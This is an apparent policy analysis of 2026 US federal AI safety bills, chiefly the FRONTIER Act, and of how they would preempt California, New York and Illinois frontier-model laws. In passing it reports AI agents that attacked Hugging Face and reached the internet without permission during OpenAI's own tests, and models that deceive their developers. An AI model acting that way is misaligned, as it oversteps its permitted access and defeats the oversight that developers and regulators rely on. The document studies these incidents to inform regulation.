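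The federal government gets advance information about AI models only if developers agree to share it, so state AI laws such as California's are the only ones that require developers to tell a government about risks from their unreleased models. If Congress preempted those laws without replacing them, no government in the United States would have a clear legal right to be told about a dangerous model before its release.

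## What would the federal bills do about catastrophic risk?

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would give the Commerce Secretary explicit power to halt an AI model that might cause a catastrophe. Developers would have to report dangerous accidents even when nobody was hurt, and the largest companies would have to hire licensed outsiders to judge their precautions. But the bill sets no maximum level of risk, and it would stop federal officials from using other powers against the same danger. Two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, are stricter, but all three bills are far from becoming law.

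### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Two more members from each party joined them. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call, and covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as catastrophic risk. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an op-ed in which the two sponsors argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

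Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). LawAI advised against passing the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

The sponsors moved in that direction on July 23, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It keeps only the core rules on frontier models, narrows preemption to three subjects, and adds the emergency power. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, still calls it "a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement power. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had worried about the June draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a statement carried by Capitol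 Releases.

The slimmer July bill drops two useful provisions of the June draft, whistleblower protections and money for CAISI. However, it covers developers with revenue of $50 million or less and requires reports of models that deceive their developers. The June draft exempted those developers and did not require those reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

H.R. 9925 narrows the definition of catastrophic risk by restoring the requirement, absent in June, that the harm come from a single incident. This brings its definition close to California's, which has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

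### What developers would have to do

H.R. 9925, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts developers into three tiers, each with its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; summaries of risks from internal use; registration |
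| Very large frontier developer | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization |

Because the bill counts spending, it would cover some companies that the states mostly exempt. A start-up that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion over three years would be a large developer under the bill, but its revenue would be well below the states' threshold of $500 million a year. The bill would still leave a gap. A laboratory that spent $20 billion before selling anything would fail the bill's revenue test, so it would have to meet only the transparency and incident-reporting requirements.

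#### Frameworks and incident reports

Within a year of enactment, a large developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework on nine topics, most of which California's SB 53 already covers. The main improvement is a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for these documents. That could end frameworks as thin as xAI's. The under secretary could probably make a company state the level of danger at which it would hold back a model, but dictating that level might exceed a rulemaking power that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes as "narrow".

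The bill copies a weakness of the state laws by letting a company loosen its framework and publish the justification up to 30 days later.

The bill's incident reporting requirements are stronger than any state's. It lists the same four kinds of incident, but counts theft of model weights and loss of control even if nobody is injured. A developer would have to tell the under secretary within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Members of the public could also file reports.

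OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under these rules, since its agents reached the internet without permission. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could argue that it had lost control of a test environment rather than the model.

#### Audits and fines

Each large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it had substantially complied with its own framework, much as in Illinois. The bill is inconsistent about whether the government would see the full audit report. One paragraph entitles the under secretary to a redacted report, but another requires developers to send an unredacted copy of anything they redact for publication.

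Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company that went a year without a required framework could owe $365 million. Unlike the state laws, the bill lets the government fine small frontier developers as well as large ones. Operating without a registration would cost a large developer $10,000 a day.

#### Independent verification

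Independent verification is a separate check on the largest companies. The verifier judges whether a company's precautions are adequate, not just whether the company follows its own rules, and also covers models that the company uses only internally.

A verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on that response. If new information overturned an earlier favorable finding, the verifier would have to report the change within a week. It would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

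The developer would have to respond to the recommendations, but the bill does not clearly require it to carry them out. Developers could be fined for violations such as refusing access, missing a report or misleading the government, but inadequate precautions are not on the list. The under secretary's licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This probably refers to failings by the verifier, though a bold regulator might try to read it as a power over developers.

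A bad report could still hurt the company. The company would have to publish a redacted version within 30 days, which could alarm customers, insurers and investors. The report would also be useful evidence in a lawsuit after an accident.

The developer would hire its own verifier, as it would an auditor under Illinois law, but a federal official could refuse or revoke the verifier's license. The official would have to revoke it if models the verifier had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the verifier had warned about the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

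### When is a catastrophic risk acceptable?

Verifiers would apply a test the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A company would pass if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

One natural way to apply this test is to compare expected values. Let *B* be the model's expected benefit in dollars, *p* the probability of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and *L* the loss if it happens. The model passes if *B* is greater than *p* × *L*.

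Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits but could cause a catastrophe that kills a million people. If a verifier values each life at $10 million, close to the figures federal agencies use, the loss would be $10 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of the catastrophe was below 1 percent. If the verifier considered human extinction instead, with eight billion deaths, the model would pass only if the chance was below about one in 800,000. The result depends heavily on which disasters a verifier takes seriously, and nobody has reliable estimates of their probabilities.

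There is a good case for weighing a model's benefits against its risks. The Food and Drug Administration does this when it approves drugs. Every capable model carries some risk, so a rule that allowed no risk would ban them all. A model that is good at finding software flaws can also help defenders fix them, which reduces the risk from other models.

The comparison with drugs is limited, though, because patients can refuse a risky drug, and those who take it also get its benefit. People killed by a pathogen that a model helped to design may never have used the model.

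The test has another flaw that better estimates would not fix. It compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, so a company can pass without adding a safeguard that is worth its cost. In the example above, suppose the chance of disaster is 0.5 percent and a $1 billion safeguard would cut it to 0.1 percent. The safeguard would reduce the expected loss from $50 billion to $10 billion, but the model passes without it because its benefits are $100 billion. The more valuable a model is, the more avoidable risk the company can leave in place.

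A verifier does not have to use this exact formula. Each applicant for a license proposes its own methods, and the under secretary decides whether they are adequate. A verifier could therefore take a stricter approach, but companies could also favor verifiers that are optimistic about AI's benefits.

### How long could an emergency order last?

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the export controls on Claude Fable 5, an order could cover training and internal use as well as release. It could apply to everyone or only to certain users. By default, it would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

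The process normally starts with a provisional order, for which the secretary needs only a preliminary determination. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. If the company waits until the last moment to ask for a hearing, the timetable looks like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
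| 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses |
| 130 | A final order issued on day 40 lapses, unless the secretary renews it |
| 220 | The first renewal lapses, unless the secretary renews it again |

A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The secretary must lift the order once the company meets the conditions stated in it or the danger has passed.

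A company could shorten the provisional order by asking for a hearing early. If it asked on day 1, the secretary would have to decide by day 31, and the order would lapse on day 38 unless a final order had replaced it.

The deadlines are risky for the government too. The secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order on essentially the same facts. So if the hearing decision came on day 46, the model could go back into use even if the secretary had concluded it was dangerous. In the table above, the government has just five days to spare.

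Companies have more reason to complain about the bill's limits on court review. No court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The hearing takes place inside the Commerce Department, before the secretary or someone the secretary appoints, although the secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this bill could also end without any ordinary court review. But Anthropic would have received written reasons, a list of conditions and access to the government's evidence at a hearing.

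Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, or $450 million over the full duration of a provisional order. Someone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill defines "imminent" loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, any model that carries such a chance today poses a "present" risk, even if no disaster is close, so the secretary could halt it years before anyone expected harm. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require the disaster to be close. Which reading applies also determines how much other federal power the bill takes away.

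### How the bill limits federal regulators

H.R. 9925 would restrict the federal government as well as the states. It would limit the president's options in an emergency, prevent the under secretary from extending the rules to smaller models, and protect verifiers from most lawsuits.

#### One way to stop a model

Under Section 8(l), any federal official, including the president, could use only an emergency order to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorize such an action unless it expressly referred to this section. A developer could sue to block any action that broke the rule.

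The argument for this clause is that without it, the protections for companies would be easy to evade. If an emergency order required reasons, hearings and an expiry date, a secretary in a hurry could instead send an export letter with none of these. The clause would also make it harder to use safety as a pretext for punishing a company for political reasons. The concern had a precedent in the Fable letter, after which Obernolte pressed the Commerce Department about its procedures.

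The objection is that if the 45 days ran out, or a judge found a procedural mistake in a final order, officials could not fall back on export controls to deal with the same imminent danger. The clause is also meant to bind the president in the kind of crisis in which presidents claim special constitutional powers. Under the Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure decision, those powers are weakest when Congress has prohibited the action, so a developer that sued would have a strong case.

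The clause would probably lead to disputes over motive, because it covers actions based "in substantial part" on imminent catastrophic risk. An official could claim to be restricting a model to keep it from foreign spies, and the company could reply that the real reason was fear of a catastrophe. Officials would also have more freedom to act against smaller dangers than against catastrophic ones. A model that threatened 40 people would fall outside the definition, so the government could still use whatever other powers it had.

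The loose definition of "imminent" allows two readings. A literal reading would give the secretary very broad power to stop models but make nearly every other federal restriction aimed at catastrophe unlawful. A narrow reading would preserve other powers for serious but distant dangers, but it would also give officials a reason to describe a danger as less urgent than it was. The narrow reading is less harmful, though the drafters could avoid the problem by defining the word precisely.

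Exclusivity does more harm than good in this form. Congress could require reasons, time limits and court review for every federal restriction on a model without abolishing all the alternatives. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made a similar complaint about a different bill, a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He wrote that the draft arguably made blocking the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

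#### Thresholds that can only rise

The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to train models with 10^26 operations, and the sponsors don't want to burden all of them. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, praised the bill for focusing on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Supporters could also argue that Congress, not an appointed official, should decide whether to regulate more companies.

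But progress also makes smaller training runs more dangerous. If better methods made training four times as efficient, a developer could match a model that now needs 10^26 operations with a quarter of that amount, and the bill would not cover the resulting model. The bill requires the under secretary to take better algorithms into account and set thresholds that capture the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but it forbids lowering the thresholds, which is the change better algorithms would most obviously require. Only a new act of Congress could correct this. A sensible alternative would be to let the under secretary lower the thresholds after public notice, perhaps with a limit on how far.

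#### Immunity for verifiers

A licensed verifier could not be sued over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for willful misconduct in cases of death or serious physical injury. Victims or their representatives would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. People who lost only property could recover nothing from the verifier, even if it had lied.

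Without some protection, there might be no verifiers, because a small firm could face claims for billions of dollars after one mistake and might not find an insurer willing to cover them. This provision gives the developer itself no immunity.

Immunity gives verifiers much less reason to be careful, because it removes most of the fear of lawsuits, which Bullock saw as almost the last check on auditors in Illinois. Federal licensing replaces some of that pressure, but a verifier that missed a fatal flaw might lose its license only after the disaster. A cap on damages would have protected small firms while still giving them a financial reason to be careful.

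### Trahan's November revision

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The biggest change is that the bill would leave stricter state laws in force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision keeps independent verifiers and would have a Commerce Department regulator evaluate advanced models and let it block dangerous ones.

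They also call it the least prescriptive of the three current proposals, with "no binding federal safety standards". A bill can include audits and fines without setting such standards, as the July version shows. It required companies to write rules, follow them and pay someone to review them critically, but it did not specify a level of danger that no model may exceed or a test that every model must pass. The power to block a model is different from a standard, because it applies to one model at a time and gives other companies no rule to follow in advance.

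In September, a coalition of safety groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged Senate leaders to have the government, not AI companies, set mandatory standards. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that leaves states free to go further. Trahan's revision appears to include the federal floor and outside scrutiny but not the mandatory standards.

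### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system in which private verifiers evaluate advanced models and developers need approval before releasing them. Schiff's earlier *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called for a law putting independent monitors inside every AI company, because some companies would not accept them voluntarily.

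Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) published the draft text of their SAFE AI Act on December 2, Targeted News Service reported. The bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs wants the bill to ensure that safety "never depends on a company's promise", according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

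| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | No | Yes | No general license reported, but models must meet federal standards and the secretary can block them |
| Evaluators | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government staff inside companies |
| Developers' liability to victims | No new liability | None reported | Liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |
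| Start | Emergency orders at once; frameworks after a year; verification later | Not reported | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

The difference between testing before release and testing before internal use matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. A system that checked models only before release could have missed those agents. The SAFE AI Act is better designed on this point. Its liability rule would presumably also let a company in Hugging Face's position claim damages from the developer.

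The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that tries to control the speed of AI development. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would not need to please the companies they inspect. But CAISI would have to recruit enough experts to work inside every major laboratory, and would probably have to compete with the laboratories for them.

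Hashim and colleagues regard the 18-month wait as the draft's biggest problem. The July FRONTIER Act would be no faster on its most important check, verification, which might not start until more than 18 months after the bill passed. The Commerce Department would have up to 180 days to write licensing rules and would then need time to license a verifier. The largest developers would get another year after that to hire one. The White House has moved faster without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that a body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

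### What are the bills' chances?

None of these proposals is likely to pass in its current form. The House referred H.R. 9925 to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and Schiff's bill is only days old. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

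Democratic control of both chambers should help with committee hearings and votes in the House. It won't be enough in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, or against a presidential veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override. The sponsors therefore need many Republicans, and so far they have only Maloy. Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking.

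Under the original FRONTIER Act bargain, Democrats would get federal safety duties and Republicans would get preemption. Trahan's revision, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act all leave stricter state laws in place, so they don't offer the main thing that Republicans such as Obernolte wanted. Those Republicans may still support safety rules if another serious accident occurs or if the AI companies ask for rules. Otherwise, a bill will probably need to include some preemption to become law in 2027.

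## Which state laws would the federal bills remove?

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July as H.R. 9925, covers less but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. These are the main requirements in California, New York and Illinois, though those states' existing laws might survive because the bill refers to "new" duties. Representative Lori Trahan's November revision would leave stricter state laws in force, but someone would have to decide which laws are stricter.

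### "Specifically regulating" development

The June draft of *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would forbid states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would therefore apply to laws already in force, and because it covers "any" model, it would protect the makers of small models as well as frontier developers.

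The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment. This includes setting the goals of training, doing the training, and deciding whether the model meets the safety thresholds for release. Four kinds of state law would be safe:

- laws of general applicability
- existing remedies under common law
- laws on activities at or after deployment, such as offering or using an AI product
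- powers that the draft itself gives to states, such as a state attorney general's power to enforce the federal rules

According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but "preempt" California's training data law, AB 2013, and part of its SB 942, which requires large AI services to watermark the images, audio and video they generate. The preemption clause treats both sets of laws the same way, but the draft would give frontier developers federal safety duties and leave watermarking to voluntary standards. For watermarking, the draft would work much like the 2025 moratorium.

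Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned a floor into "a federal ceiling". The draft would go further than some ceilings, because a state could not keep even a development rule identical to the federal one.

#### Bullock's functional test

The number of other state laws removed would depend on the phrase "specifically regulating", which Bullock says appears in no existing preemption statute. Bullock considers it narrower than "relating to", which would cover any state law with a connection to the subject, but broader than "expressly regulates", a phrase from the federal law on spam email that covers only state laws that name the subject in their text. Congress is also considering wording similar to "relating to". A bill summary from Senator Blackburn's office describes preemption of state laws "related to" regulating frontier developers'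 management of catastrophic risk.

Bullock expects courts to apply a functional test under the June wording, looking at what a state law does and not just how the state describes it. Under that test, a law would be preempted if its main effect was to regulate development, or if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop models.

The main support for this is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had barred slaughterhouses from butchering pigs that could not walk and had banned the sale of their meat. The Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that the sales ban regulated selling, not slaughtering, and held that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that broke it. By the same logic, a state could not avoid preemption under the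 June draft by banning the sale of models trained in a way it disliked.

On this reading, the draft would almost certainly displace several laws that have little to do with catastrophes. Bullock's examples include a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, Colorado's new AI law, and some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions. It is less clear whether the draft would displace state laws on chatbots for children, because these laws regulate the companies that operate chatbots, but an operator might be able to comply only by retraining its model.

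Americans for Responsible Innovation bases a broader objection on that uncertainty in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026). The group argues that the line between development and deployment does not hold because the core safety work happens during development. A state could regulate how a company offers a dangerous model but not the development work that makes the model less dangerous.

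#### The narrower reading

Some commentators thought the June draft would displace only the three state laws on frontier models and future laws like them. Bullock would accept that as a reasonable exchange for federal rules on the same subjects, but doubts that a court would read the clause so narrowly. That doubt seems right, because the clause never mentions catastrophic risk and Trahan's own office listed a watermarking law among the laws it would displace.

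Bullock's test may be too broad, though. The draft's statement of purpose refers to state rules "specifically targeting" development, and the sponsors' summary of the June draft uses the same phrase. "Targeting" suggests that a law's aim matters as well as its effect. The clause in *Harris* had no limiting word like "specifically", and Bullock acknowledges that it was broader. A court could therefore apply *Harris* to a disguised rule about training but not to a child safety law that happened to make some companies retrain their models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects hard cases where a chatbot law requires changes before release.

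Bullock worries more about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as AI becomes more dangerous and political support for regulation grows. The federal system of licensed verifiers would expire on the same day as the three-year ban, so states could get their powers back just as the main federal check on developers disappeared.

### Three subjects and no end date

H.R. 9925 drops the distinction between development and deployment as the main test. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

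- Risk transparency covers what a developer discloses, to the state or anyone else, about its precautions against catastrophe, its test results and its models' capabilities.
- Outside auditing covers assessments of a developer's handling of catastrophic risk by anyone else. It includes requirements to obtain an approval or to give outsiders access to a model.
- Incident reporting covers what a developer must tell governments about safety or security incidents involving AI models.

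States would keep their general laws, their laws protecting minors and their rules on how state agencies buy and use AI. They could also regulate companies and people that use AI, as long as they did not impose duties on developers related to developing or releasing models.

This is much closer to the exchange that Bullock wanted. Colorado's law and the Texas ban would mostly remain in force because they do not concern the three subjects. AB 2013 would too, unless a court decided that its training data summaries relate to assessing catastrophic risks.

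The incident reporting category, however, is too loosely written. The other two categories are tied to catastrophic risk, but this one covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", which need not be catastrophic or involve a frontier model. A state rule requiring the maker of an AI diagnostic tool to report injuries to patients would fit that wording, even though H.R. 9925 does not itself require such reports. The category's heading, "Frontier AI Incident Reporting", gives the state a good argument for a narrower reading. Still, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns that drafting problems could extend the clause to safety laws for patients and consumers.

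H.R. 9925 also does not expressly protect common law, as the June draft did. Ordinary negligence and product liability law probably count as generally applicable, so most lawsuits would survive. But the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that state "requirements" for medical devices included common-law duties, and section 9 uses the same word. If victims sued a developer for failing to warn the public about a bad test result, the developer could cite that case, because the victims would be trying to enforce a duty to disclose.

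Preemption under the July bill would not expire. If the federal rules turned out to be too weak, states would have to persuade Congress to change them, whereas under the June draft they could have waited three years for preemption to expire.

### What does "new" mean?

H.R. 9925 does not define "new", and the word could decide whether SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 survive.

The word might mean "created after the federal act". California could then keep enforcing SB 53 but could not add to it. This is its ordinary meaning, and the drafting history gives it some support. The June draft barred states from continuing laws in effect, while section 9 omits those words. The bill does bar states from "enforcing" certain laws as well as adopting them, but that could refer only to laws that a state passes later.

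"New" might instead mean "beyond what the federal act requires". California could then enforce only duties that matched the federal ones. It could probably fine a large developer for having no safety framework, since the federal bill would require one too. New York's requirement that developers describe their precautions "in detail" would be vulnerable to preemption if federal regulations required less. A duty to send a separate incident report to a state agency would be harder to classify. The state could argue that sending the same facts to a second office is not a "substantive" obligation, another word the bill does not define.

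The sponsors seem to have wanted the clause to do more than it clearly does under either reading. Rep. Lori Trahan's office wrote in its July summary that the clause is "aimed at" closely related state statutes, and named all three laws as examples. That is hard to reconcile with a clause that affects only future obligations. If the sponsors simply wanted to remove the three laws, they could have deleted the word "new" from the clause.

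The text alone better supports the view that existing laws would survive. Congress can write a clause that explicitly displaces additional requirements, as it did in the meat inspection law, and it usually has no reason to use "new" for that purpose. Courts also give little weight to a summary from one member's office when it conflicts with the statute's words. But a judge who thought Congress wanted a single national system might well disagree, and companies would have a strong incentive to sue.

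Even if the bill is read to preserve the three laws, it would freeze them, so California could not widen its definition of an incident and New York's regulator could not require new kinds of reports. If the bill became law in 2027, a company could also argue that Illinois's audit requirement was still a new obligation, because it was enacted in 2026 but does not begin until 2028.

If Section 9 is read as removing the state laws, it would do so as soon as the bill became law, because it has no delayed start. The federal duties would phase in over a year or more, which would leave a gap. Carson objects that preemption would be immediate while the market for outside assessment "will take years to set up". Congress could fix this by delaying preemption of each state duty until its federal replacement was working.

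### Six state rules under the three clauses

The table applies the clauses to six rules for frontier developers. It assumes that a state passes each rule after the federal bill becomes law and that the rule requires something the federal bill does not, so the rule is new under either reading. The November column is provisional because it is based only on Trahan's summary.

| State rule | June draft | H.R. 9925 as introduced | November revision |
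|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Falls (clear) | Falls (clear) | Survives if stricter (arguable) |
| Have an outside audit every year | Falls (clear) | Falls (clear) | Survives if stricter (arguable) |
| Report incidents within 24 hours | Probably survives for released models (arguable) | Falls (clear) | Survives if it covers every incident the federal rule covers (clear) |
| Do not release a model that fails a weapons test | Probably falls (arguable) | Probably survives if the developer runs the test (arguable) | Survives (clear) |
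| Pay for mass harm even without fault | Probably survives for released models (arguable) | Survives (clear) | Survives (clear) |
| Do not retaliate against whistleblowers | Probably survives (arguable) | Survives (clear) | Survives (clear) |

The first two clauses most clearly cover state rules on safety frameworks and audits. A safety framework governs how a company tests a model and decides whether to release it, which the June draft counts as development. An audit checks the same decisions. DLA Piper also thought the June wording could displace all three state frontier laws. H.R. 9925 names both frameworks and audits directly, but its transparency category covers only disclosure, so a state might still require a company to follow a framework the company had published under federal law.

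Under the June draft, whether a state can require the 24-hour report depends partly on whether the incident happens before or after deployment. If a customer loses control of a released model, the state is regulating something that happened after deployment. If a thief steals the weights of an unreleased model, the state can't use that defense, but it can still argue that reporting a theft does not change how anyone develops a model. The draft also defines deployment as making a model available for use, without specifying to whom. A company that gives a model to its own staff may therefore have deployed it, which would help states regulate internal use.

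The release ban is the hardest case, but the developer would probably win under the June draft. The state would argue that it was only regulating the distribution of a finished product. The developer would reply that the draft's definition of development includes deciding whether a model meets safety thresholds for release, and that the ban works like the sales ban in *Harris*.

A state rule requiring a weapons test would probably survive H.R. 9925 if the developer runs the test itself and need not disclose the result, because the rule would involve no disclosure, outside assessment or incident report. If the state required an outside laboratory to run the test, the rule would fall within the auditing category.

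The developer might still argue that the ban obstructed the federal system for weighing a model's benefits against its risks. Under *Geier v. American Honda*, a state rule that falls outside an express preemption clause can still be preempted by implication. But the sponsors' July summary says that the bill "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies", and the clause that makes emergency orders the exclusive remedy applies only to federal officials. The state therefore has the stronger argument, though it could still lose.

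A liability law aimed at AI developers would not count as a generally applicable law or an existing common-law remedy, so under the June draft it would need to qualify for the protection for laws on activities after deployment. That protection should apply if a released model causes the harm, but perhaps not if a model escapes during training. H.R. 9925 does not include liability among its three subjects, but it separately shields licensed verifiers from most state claims, so victims would have to sue the developer.

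State whistleblower laws regulate how a company treats its employees, not how it trains models. One could still argue that the June draft would preempt them, because Trahan's office listed whistleblower standards among the state protections it wanted to move to the federal level. H.R. 9925 clearly would not preempt them, because its transparency category covers disclosure "by a developer", and an employee who warns the authorities is not disclosing on the company's behalf.

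H.R. 9925 would bar the mild rules that states have already passed but leave room for harsher ones. A state could not require a company to publish its safety plan, but it might be able to ban the company's model or make the company pay damages for every death the model caused. Companies that supported the bill to avoid state paperwork could face these harsher measures instead if legislators turn to them.

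### Who decides which rule is "more protective"?

Under Trahan's revision, state laws "more protective" than the federal bill would survive. That test is easy to apply to deadlines, but harder to apply to the many rules that differ in more than one way. For example, a state might send its own inspectors into a laboratory once a year, while the federal government might require a private verifier to report every six months. The state's inspectors would be more independent, but the federal checks would be more frequent.

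A stricter rule can also create a new danger. Suppose a state required developers to deposit their model weights with a state laboratory for testing. The laboratory might find a flaw that the developer had missed, but thieves would have another place to steal the weights from. Whether the rule is more protective depends on how secure the laboratory is and whether theft is a greater threat than misuse by ordinary customers, and judges are poorly placed to assess either.

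If the bill didn't say who decides whether a state rule is preempted, courts would decide. A company could sue before the rule took effect, or ignore it and raise preemption as a defense. Different courts might reach different answers, and an appeal could take longer than several generations of models last. The Commerce Department would be faster and could ask CAISI for technical advice. But giving it the final decision would give a veto over state laws to the executive branch, which has spent a year attacking them.

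The Clean Air Act is a possible model for a compromise. California decides whether its car emission standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency can refuse to permit them only on a few grounds, such as that California's judgment was arbitrary. Under a similar system for AI, a state would have to explain why its rule was stricter, and the Commerce Department would need a good reason to disagree.

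Congress would also have to choose between comparing whole laws and comparing individual rules. SB 53 sets a later deadline for most incident reports than H.R. 9925, but only SB 53 protects whistleblowers. If a court compared the laws as a whole, California might keep its later deadline because of its whistleblower rules, or lose both. Comparing rule by rule would remove California's deadline and keep its whistleblower protection, which makes more sense for a federal minimum.

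#### When two rules conflict

A company can usually satisfy both a federal floor and a stricter state rule by following the stricter one, but not when the two rules are incompatible. For example, a state might require developers to run safety tests on every model each month, and the Commerce Secretary might then issue an emergency order forbidding all internal use of one model. The developer could not obey both, because testing the model requires using it. The federal order would prevail through conflict preemption, even if the state's rule was more protective in general.

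A less obvious conflict arises when federal law permits something that a state forbids. H.R. 9925 lets companies redact published documents to protect public safety. If a state banned such redactions, a company could obey both laws by publishing the documents in full. But doing so might reveal how to get around a model's safeguards, and a court could find that the state law obstructed what Congress wanted.

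A federal floor would not resolve conflicts between two states' laws. One state might require developers to keep records of dangerous requests for five years so that investigators could use them, while another required developers to delete them after a month to protect privacy. Both could claim to be more protective, and neither state's law outranks the other's. A company might be able to treat users in the two states differently, but it could not follow conflicting rules about how to train a single national model.

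Broadband Breakfast asks whether a federal floor would leave the industry with the same patchwork of state laws it has now. The patchwork on catastrophic risk is small now because the three state laws are so similar. A floor would not stop it from growing if states began to require different tests or different limits on training.

Congress could avoid some of these disputes by defining "more protective" separately for each duty. Federal health privacy rules similarly list ways a state law can be "more stringent". For AI, the list could include a shorter reporting deadline, a wider definition of an incident or more frequent audits. It would not settle whether a requirement to deposit model weights with a state laboratory is more protective, so the bill would still need to name someone to decide such cases.

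## Can minimal rules still deal with severe risks?

A rule can be minimal because it is narrow, covering only a few companies and dangers, or because it is weak, requiring little of the companies it covers. Supporters of light AI regulation have good arguments for narrow rules, but most of these arguments don't support weak ones. The main exception is competition with China, which is an argument against any rule that slows American developers down a lot.

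### Narrow rules and weak rules

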